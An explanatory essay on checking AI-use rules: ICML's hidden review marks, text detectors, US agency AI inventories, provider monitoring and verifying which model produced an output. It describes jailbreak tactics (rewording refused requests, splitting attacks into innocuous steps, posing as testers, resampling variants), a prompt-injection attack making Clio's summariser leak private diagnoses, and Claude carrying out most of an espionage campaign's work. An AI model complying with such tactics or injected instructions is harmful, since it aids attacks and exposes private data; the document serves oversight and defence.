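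The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) built a check on reviewers' AI use into the papers under review. It offered two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B let them use the models to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so all the reviewers under the ban had agreed to it.

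*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put a hidden mark in the file of every submitted paper. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model and copied its answer into the review, the mark would usually leave a recognisable trace. In trials before the submission deadline, this worked more than 80% of the time with most models. A person checked each flagged review to rule out mistakes.

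The organisers found traces in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. ICML expects authors to review in return for having their own papers reviewed, and it had warned that it could reject all the papers of reviewers who failed in their duties. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing under this arrangement, and the conference rejected the 497 papers connected with them. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may also give the names of people who violate its rules to other conferences or journals that ask for them.

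This evidence is much stronger than a judgement about writing style, because a reviewer working without a model would almost never produce the trace. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. However, the check could detect only one way of using a model, and the organisers expected it to catch only the most careless violations. The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, which allowed reviewers to use models. The rate under the ban was therefore higher, even before counting the violations that the check missed.

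The check also failed to deter hundreds of reviewers, who were caught even though word of the hidden mark had been public for almost the entire review period. Some may not have heard about it, and others may have forgotten which policy they were under. The organisers made no claims about the reviewers' intentions. Nobody knows how many reviewers the check did deter, because no comparable group worked under the same ban without a mark.

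### Why a detector is weak evidence against one person

ICML could plant a mark because it controlled the files that reviewers received. A teacher or editor usually has only the finished text, so they have to rely on a detector that looks for the style of AI writing. ICML chose not to use such detectors.

The best AI detectors now rarely mistake ordinary human writing for AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that recent language models mistook almost none of 9,687 human-written documents for AI. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts, though with a sample that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

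Other tests have produced more errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two openly available detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable chatbots didn't yet exist. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, or about 0.3%, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. In that case, two equally accurate detectors with this overlap would each be wrong about 5.5% of the time. Requiring both to agree therefore greatly reduces false accusations, but thousands of human authors would still be accused.

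How much a flag proves also depends on how many people are breaking the rule. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are by AI, it flags 90 AI essays and 9 human ones, so about one accused student in eleven is innocent. If only 10 are by AI, it flags 9 AI essays and about 10 human ones, so more than half of the accused are innocent. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count of AI essays for the whole class, but this doesn't help a teacher decide whether a particular student cheated.

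Detectors also flag text that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and they flagged none of the originals. After an AI model lightly edited similar abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. AI had changed the text, so the detectors were not exactly wrong, but many journals allow such editing, and a flag can't show whether the author asked for better grammar or for the whole argument. The same study found that software for disguising AI text reduced detection of AI rewrites to below 4%, so honest authors who accept a few corrections may be more likely to be flagged than cheats who disguise their text.

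An AI detector's score can be misleading. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI" could mean a 98% probability that AI wrote the text or that 98% of the text looks like AI, and neither proves how a particular person produced it. It also cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Detectors have improved since then, and Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants. But the 2023 results show that false accusations can fall more heavily on some groups than others, and punishing people who have done nothing wrong also weakens the incentive to comply.

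A detector can still help decide which papers to examine. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. ICLR said it would use detectors to help select papers for closer review, while relying on its senior reviewers to identify problems such as invented references. An editor can check whether a reference exists, and an author can dispute the finding.

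### Government agencies that list their own AI

Since December 2020, US federal agencies have been under orders to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later wrote this requirement into law. Agencies declare these uses themselves, so an auditor can ask both whether the entries are correct and whether the list is complete.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 civilian agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five gave comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was already in use, and two listed systems that were not AI. The agencies' explanations included staff errors and different readings of the instructions, according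 to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*.

The other three agencies reported no AI. One was the Small Business Administration, which didn't publish an inventory until March 2026. Yet FedScoop reports that it had used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a tool for preventing fraud in pandemic loans, and that it had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) reports that officials could not explain why earlier inventories were missing, citing staff turnover and a lack of records.

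GAO auditors looked more closely at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, in a March report also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2025, the agency's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI. The public could not see 65 of them because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. The auditors, who could see the internal inventory, found at least one fault in 62 entries. For example, more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

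The auditors read other documents and interviewed officials to find uses that were missing from the inventory altogether. They learned that criminal investigators were using contractors' AI tools to gather information online, none of which was listed. An earlier GAO audit had found that the inventory also omitted the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI.

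Most of the omissions seem to have come from confusion rather than concealment. Officials responsible for the missing tools said they didn't know the rules covered AI from contractors. The agency had stopped its quality reviews after staff cuts, and nobody had searched thousands of contract documents for AI. But the criminal investigators also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to outsiders.

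Checking improved the inventory. The IRS began adding entries for ID.me after the first audit, and the investigators planned to add seven more uses, though they attributed this to clearer instructions from the White House budget office. But the auditors needed internal records and interviews to find the omissions, which a member of the public could not have found from the published list alone.

The inventories listed more than 3,600 AI uses in 2025, up from about 2,133 in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both new uses and better reporting. The longer list therefore doesn't prove that agencies are using much more AI, or that they are leaving less out.

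### From essays to dangerous uses

The high rates of violation in these cases probably don't carry over to uses that could do grave harm. Many people see nothing wrong with letting AI improve an essay, but few would use it to help build a weapon, even if nobody was watching. Still, an admissions office can tolerate a few cheats, whereas if 1,000 organisations could each use AI to cause a disaster and 99% of them behave well, that leaves ten that might not.

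The cases also involve people who had little reason to hide what they did. ICML caught reviewers who copied a model's answer into a form, and a government with a secret programme would be more careful. Its opponents would also spend far more on detecting it than a conference spends on policing reviews, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would help concealment or detection more.

Researchers could measure these violations only because they had the writing itself and older writing to compare it with. If a hospital secretly has a model rank its patients, outsiders have no text to test. So the lack of comparable figures for more dangerous uses is not evidence that people are following the rules.

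None of the cases isolates the effect of checking. A conference could do that by giving two random groups of reviewers the same ban and telling only one group that it would check. Without such a test, the evidence that people often break unchecked rules is stronger than the evidence that checking would have made them comply.

The problems with the government inventories carry over more directly, because they didn't depend on anyone wanting to cheat. An agency that doesn't know what its contractors are using can't declare it accurately, whether the software checks identities or selects targets. The exemptions also cover some of the highest-stakes uses. Agencies may leave certain law-enforcement and national-security uses out of their public lists, and GAO noted in a 2025 report on generative AI that the Department of Defense doesn't have to submit an inventory.

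## What a provider can see on its own servers

The auditors who examined the US tax agency found missing AI tools by reading documents and interviewing officials. A company that hosts a model has more evidence, because every request passes through its servers. Suppose a clerk at the hospital pastes forty referral letters into a hosted model and asks it to put the patients in order. The provider may have checked the clerk's account. A program may scan the request for signs of misuse, the provider may store it, and an employee may eventually read it and suspend the account.

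### The account

A provider learns little more from an ordinary account than an email address, a payment method and the network address the requests come from. Providers ask for more when a customer wants a sensitive capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its checks in *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual has to show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Somebody who verifies an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when needed, for example to decide an appeal. So far Anthropic asks for these checks in only a few situations, so a clerk who wants help with letters might never face one.

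OpenAI checks people who want to use its models for advanced security work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must show a government ID and pass a know-your-customer check, like those banks run on new customers. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a login key stored on a physical device, and those without one return to standard access. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, the programme is now called Daybreak Access and has Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI plans to keep widening it, with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

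OpenAI's application form requires organizations to describe their professional use case and how they plan to benefit from the access. Their answers become part of the contract, so a customer who lied could be in breach. But the answers are still the customer's own account of its purpose, the same kind of evidence as the statement that applicants to the public policy programme signed.

Even a carefully verified account may not identify the person using it. OpenAI has introduced checks for organizations that use its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that these checks verify the organization, not the individual user.

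The request may not come from the hospital. Software identifies itself to an API with a key, a long string of characters, and anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. It also describes a French-speaking activist who spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist's software searched published code for keys and switched between them, so its requests blended in with the real owners' requests. In such cases, Anthropic writes, the activity "is attributed to the credential's legitimate owner".

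Another criminal in the same report got past identity checks at other companies by sending people to a fake verification page that relayed everything to the real one. Once the victims had proved who they were, the criminal took over the session. An identity check shows that a real person with a real document took part, but somebody else may control the account afterwards.

### The automated check

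A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case harmless and suspicious. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* describes classifiers that filter both requests and answers, and notes that they are often small AI models themselves. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the filter can block the request or the reply, though clever wording can sometimes get past it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have checks that block forbidden cyber activity, such as developing ransomware, as each request arrives. The clerk's request contains nothing that such a filter is built to detect.

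Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some worrying ones. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, sorted a random sample of conversations with Claude into groups on similar subjects. A version of Claude rated how worrying each group was, from 1 to 5, and they compared these ratings with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged the group. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers with questions about security, and players of *Dungeons & Dragons* who listed their characters' weapons. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic forbids, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, although Claude can be wrong too, and it covers the classifiers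 of 2024.

### False alarms

When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. AI detectors have the same problem with student essays, but a provider handles far more text and looks for something far less common. If 1,000 of a provider's 1 billion exchanges broke a rule, a classifier that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges would flag 990 violations and about 1 million harmless exchanges. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

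If a second check of the same quality made mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm about 980 of the 990 violations but only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. Reviewers could read the remaining flags in about 165 hours, and about half of those flags would be right.

In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes. A list of fantasy weapons could set off a false alarm in any classifier that looks for violent language. If the second check repeated 10% of the first one's million false alarms, 100,000 would remain, and about one in a hundred of the remaining flags would be correct.

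A provider can also add up the flags on each account. Suppose a weaker classifier flags 20% of a violator's requests and 1% of everyone else's, and each account sends 100 requests. If the flags are independent, a violator has a 99.8% chance of getting at least ten flags, while an honest user has less than one chance in ten million. So flags that are very weak evidence individually can together be strong evidence about an account. But for some honest users, the flags aren't independent. A security tester whom companies pay to attack their own systems sends suspicious requests all day, so adding up her flags makes her look more like a violator.

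### The stored record

To add up flags or look back at a conversation, the provider needs records, and how long it keeps them depends on the product and the contract. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit on storing API requests and answers, unless the customer has agreed otherwise or Anthropic needs them for longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. When individual users delete a conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026) quotes a similar default from OpenAI, which keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer.

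Providers may keep flagged material for much longer. An older Anthropic policy, *How long do you store personal data?*, allowed the company to keep flagged prompts from consumer services for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. But nothing in the clerk's request would trigger a flag. If the model gives a patient an appointment six weeks away, a provider with a 30-day limit will normally have deleted the request before she sees a doctor.

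Some organizations have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the answers. A hospital has good reason to want one, since referral letters contain private medical information. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with the others. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic left trusted organizations with such agreements out of the safety investigations it ran with Clio.

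Anthropic has since restricted this option for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers who want to use its Mythos-class models have had to accept 30 days of data retention since 9 June 2026. This applies even if they have a zero-retention agreement for other models, and even if they access the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

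The policy is a response to attacks that are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker can try to get around a refusal by sending hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request. If each version has a 1% chance of working, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of working at least once. The attack is plain when all 300 are viewed together, but any one of them looks like an oddly worded question. The policy doesn't affect less capable models, one of which may be able to rank forty patients.

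### Summaries of millions of conversations

In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for finding out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Another model then writes a title and a short summary for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information.

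Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so the expense of reading them is no longer much of an obstacle to monitoring.

Anthropic also runs Clio in a different mode to catch violators. These runs skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts. One run revealed many accounts used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. Another run led to accounts used to resell access to Claude.

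Clio works by finding patterns, so it is little help in detecting rare violations. Tamkin and colleagues write that it could miss a single example of extreme misuse and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent, so a provider couldn't use it to show that no hospital was ranking its patients.

Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun to let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people were delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo.

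The three groups chose their own questions and could publish results that Anthropic didn't like, but they saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, less than 5% of the categories in each study. The pilot gave outsiders a view they could not have had otherwise, but it would not let them verify a claim about Anthropic itself, because Anthropic supplied all the data.

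### Review and suspension

Anthropic says it doesn't automatically act against accounts based on Clio's results alone. It also says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains from Mythos-class models. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

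A reviewer who opened the clerk's conversation would see forty letters and a ranked list. She would understand the request better than a classifier could, but she still wouldn't know whether the hospital followed the ranking, or whether a doctor had already ranked the patients and only wanted to compare the two lists.

If a reviewer finds a violation, the provider can ban the account. Anthropic has also passed information about serious cases to authorities, other companies and victims. A ban is most effective when the violator still needs the model. The 2026 misuse report describes a user, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic banned the user, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which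 runs on the agency's own premises with other models.

### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second.

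Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The report gives no date for the start of the attacks, so the time to detection is unknown, but the group broke into some of its targets before Anthropic detected the campaign.

The 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and the surveillance of dissidents. It rarely gives detection times, but attackers used stolen keys for three weeks in one case and a month in another, which gives some idea. Attacks can move much faster. The criminals in the three-week case belonged to a loose network that once went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring at this speed can end a campaign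 and help later victims, but it comes too late for the first ones.

The model's refusals did not reliably prevent misuse either. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

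Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. They found that the most dangerous users often look ordinary. GTG-1002, for example, received the highest possible risk score but used 30 known attack techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had Claude link the techniques into a whole operation with little human help.

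Anthropic caught, selected and described all of these cases itself. They show that a provider can find serious misuse on its own servers, but not how much it misses. Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own models, so if someone divides a task among several providers, each sees only part of it.

### Why the text rarely reveals the purpose

Even a provider that read every word would often be unable to tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. GTG-1002's operators took advantage of this by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate by itself. A real tester might send exactly the same requests, but she would have the consent of the system's owner, given in a contract the provider has never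 seen.

Better classifiers don't solve this problem, because the information they would need is not in the text. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who ask for help scanning a network are honest testers, and that attackers word their requests the same way. After reading one of these requests, a perfect reader would still think there was a 1% chance that it came from an attacker, the same as before reading it.

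Trained refusals have the same weakness. The 2026 report describes two Iranian units that used Claude to build surveillance tools. Claude refused when they openly asked for propaganda or profiles of people, but the safeguards let through many requests for the software itself, such as a tool for matching phone numbers to identities.

Still, many users give their purpose away. One user in the report said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and others told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese government. A long series of requests can also reveal a purpose that no single request would. Monitoring is therefore better at catching careless violators than those who expect someone to read their messages.

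Providers can look for evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic now has a verification programme for security work that could serve either attackers or defenders, so that legitimate defenders can continue it. This makes lying harder, but a genuine security firm could still attack a system without permission. For the hospital, the provider would have to ask who uses the ranking and whether a doctor reviews it, and then either trust the answer or send somebody to check.

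### The privacy objection

All this monitoring requires a company to hold, and sometimes read, what people tell a model in confidence. Identity checks add passports and photographs of faces. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic's announcement worried some users about what might happen to their data. The patients whose letters the hospital clerk pasted in never chose the provider and may not know it exists.

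Summaries can leak private information too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. Their hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person discussed with Claude. The attacker sends many fake conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them with it. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends 49, and Clio keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it. The fakes also contain instructions that trick the summarising model into including the target's disease in the summary.

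In tests on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones, the attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases and almost never gave a wrong answer. It worked on fewer targets when Clio had to process 100,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access, but questioned how practical the attack would be. For the 2026 pilot, it commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London and says its protections held. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that the audit rules out their attack.

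A provider can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by limiting who can look and for how long, as Anthropic does with its approved reviewers and 30-day deletion. It can also monitor closely only where the possible harm is great. Anthropic's compulsory retention follows this approach, since it applies only to the most capable models. Even with these measures, users still have to trust the company to follow its own rules.

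Bluemke and colleagues suggest techniques that would require less trust. Cryptography can prove one fact from a record and hide the rest. For example, it could prove to a barman that a customer is old enough without showing him the name and address on her driving licence. An outside auditor could run an agreed test on a provider's logs, with proof that the test ran correctly, and learn only the result. The test might count how often the hospital sent several patients' letters in one request. This would also ease the problem of overseeing the auditor, who would never hold the letters.

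In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues found that general-purpose software for these techniques was still lacking and that some of them needed a lot of computation. The techniques also suit a verifier who already knows what to count. An investigator looking for misuse that nobody has thought of needs to explore the data, and she has to learn which accounts are involved to stop the people responsible. Anthropic's safety runs therefore leave out some of Clio's privacy protections. A provider can reduce the conflict between privacy and verification by narrowing what it looks for, but it will then miss more misuse.

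### Legal duties to keep logs

So far, retention has depended mainly on what providers and customers agree. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will make some records mandatory. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that put such systems on the market and the organizations that deploy them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would cover a patient's six-week wait, but the logs need not contain the full text of every request.

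These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

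Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act's list includes triaging emergency patients but not booking appointments. If the hospital used its booking system for emergency triage without saying so, the duty to keep logs could apply, but a regulator who believed the hospital's declaration would have no reason to ask for the logs.

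## Proving which model produced an output

A provider's log may record that the hospital sent forty letters to model M and received a ranked list, but another model could have written the list. Auditors approved a particular version of M. If the provider uses a different model or version, the auditors' findings about mistakes and refusals describe a model that the hospital isn't using.

Providers have commercial reasons to make such a swap. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model when the servers are busy, skipping some of a model's layers, or reusing an answer to a similar question. Another is quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less precision. Developers often use 16 bits for each weight. Using 4 bits cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, but limits each weight to 16 possible values. A quantized model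 may give similar answers to the original, but tests of the original don't show that the quantized model refuses the same requests.

Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped Claude from choosing the most likely next word. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in its replies to English questions. The paper also mentions tests of companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the original by a crude measure of how the model used its tools.

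The text of an output seldom reveals whether the provider has swapped the approved model for another. A short reply like "Tuesday at ten" looks the same whichever model wrote it. A different answer to the same question doesn't prove a swap, because the approved model generates words partly at random and may vary its answers. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, since the provider can tell it what to say.

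### Comparing many answers

A customer who can only send prompts and read answers can look for patterns across many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, is an early version of this approach. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ, and tests whether the two collections differ more than two samples from one model would. The method requires trusted samples but no help from the provider.

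The method works poorly when a provider swaps the model only some of the time, because most answers are then genuine. According to Song, later research found that it fails when the provider swaps 20% or fewer of the answers.

A 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then checks how highly the copy ranks the words in the service's answer. The method couldn't reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original.

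A provider that knows the test can also prepare for it. One simple test measures how improbable the service's text is, on average, under the trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues beat this test with a quantized model by adjusting its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, until the average matched the original's. The test then did little better than guessing.

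### Why the same run can give different answers

A more direct check is to run the approved model again on the same request. The model's random choices are not a serious obstacle, because software calculates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers.

Rounding is a bigger problem. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips that run AI models add huge quantities of numbers, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other customers' requests the server is handling.

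The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and each word influences all the later ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, always took its highest-scoring next word, and got 80 different answers. A verifier that demanded an exact match would therefore accuse many honest providers.

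### Replaying an answer with the same seed

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far the provider's word choices are from the verifier's instead of requiring an exact match. The verifier needs the model's weights, the request, the answer, the seed, and the provider's procedure for choosing words.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If token *i* has score *ℓ*ᵢ and noise *g*ᵢ, and the temperature is *T*, its total is

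*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

The verifier recalculates these totals with the same seed. If *v* is the token with the highest recalculated total and the provider chose token *c*, the gap at that step is *z*ᵥ − *z*꜀. The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, and small when the total for *c* is close to the total for *v*.

Suppose the provider returns a booking with three tokens, "Tuesday", "ten" and "urgent", and the temperature is 1. The verifier might calculate:

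| Verifier's top token | Score + noise | Provider's token | Score + noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.50 + 0.90 = 2.40 | Tuesday | 1.50 + 0.90 = 2.40 | 0 |
| nine | 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.50 | ten | 1.00 + 0.49 = 1.49 | 0.01 |
| routine | 3.00 + 0.20 = 3.20 | urgent | 1.00 + 0.40 = 1.40 | 1.80 |

Rounding could easily explain "ten", which was almost tied with "nine", but it is a poor explanation for "urgent". The average gap of about 0.60 is far higher than an honest provider would normally produce, but three tokens are too few to be sure. In tests of one model, honest runs also produced gaps of around 1.8, though only about once in 10,000 tokens. The verifier therefore limits the influence of extreme gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on machines it trusts.

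The verifier feeds the request and the provider's answer into the model as one text and gets the scores for every position at once. This is faster than having the verifier generate its own answer token by token. An early disagreement also doesn't distort later comparisons, because each score is based on the provider's preceding text.

### How much text a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open-weight models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. Some runs were honest but used different chips or software. Others changed one thing, such as using 4-bit weights, the wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The researchers used half the tokens to set up their detectors and the other half to test them.

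The results are reported as AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered model looks more suspicious than one from the unaltered model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For 4-bit quantization, the AUC was above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

This figure overstates accuracy a little because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would wrongly flag many honest providers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models, the AUC at 300 tokens was 0.9993. When the researchers counted only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

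Subtler changes took more text to detect. Detecting a reduction in the precision of the model's working memory for earlier text took up to 10,000 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of DiFR couldn't reliably detect the small temperature change even with that many, unless the verifier used the same kind of chip and software as the provider. Small changes require this much text because they leave most tokens unchanged. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, and often more than 95% still matched after a minor alteration.

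The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept. One honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B used different software, and its gaps were about as large as those caused by the reduced-precision memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that run out of their main honest baseline. A regulator would have to make the same decision, and might exclude a provider that had done nothing wrong.

Replaying is inexpensive because running a model typically costs only a few dollars per million tokens, and a verifier can check a random sample. If a provider swaps the model in 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one swapped answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it swaps only one answer in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%. Even if the sample includes a swapped answer, that answer may be too short to reveal the swap. DiFR is therefore much better at showing that a provider generally runs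 the right model than that M wrote a particular patient's booking.

A simple version of the test works without the provider's cooperation. When the temperature is zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the verifier needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five companies that offered the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision original, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more, but two of them had put the prompts in an older format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass the test by using the right model only when the temperature is zero.

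For ordinary requests, the provider has to let customers set the seed, because otherwise it could try many seeds until M gave the answer the provider wanted. A bigger limitation is that the check requires the model's weights. Anyone can replay an open-weight model, and a developer can check its own servers, but a hospital that rents a closed model can't do either. It could ask an auditor who has the weights, but the auditor would then have to read the patients' letters.

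### Making every run identical

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. It fixes the type of chip and the version of all the software, and it always adds numbers in the same order. In the company's tests, 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 chips matched exactly. The method slowed answers by only about 1.8%. Results from an older chip, the A100, never exactly matched those from the H100.

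With exact matching, a verifier only has to compare two files to check an answer. A single changed token exposes a swap, whereas DiFR would miss it because it averages over tokens. EigenAI could therefore catch a provider that changed only "routine" to "urgent" in one booking. But every verifier has to use the same type of chip and software as the provider, and still needs the weights.

Normally, nobody reruns the model. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, and for a limited time anyone can challenge it. A committee then reruns the request, and the operator loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of the members confirm the answer. This is the deterrence argument again. Alves and colleagues calculate that cheating doesn't pay if

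(1 − *π*) × *G* < *π* × *S*,

where *π* is the chance of a challenge, *G* the gain from cheating and *S* the lost deposit. If the gain is 10 and the deposit is 100, a chance of about 9% is enough.

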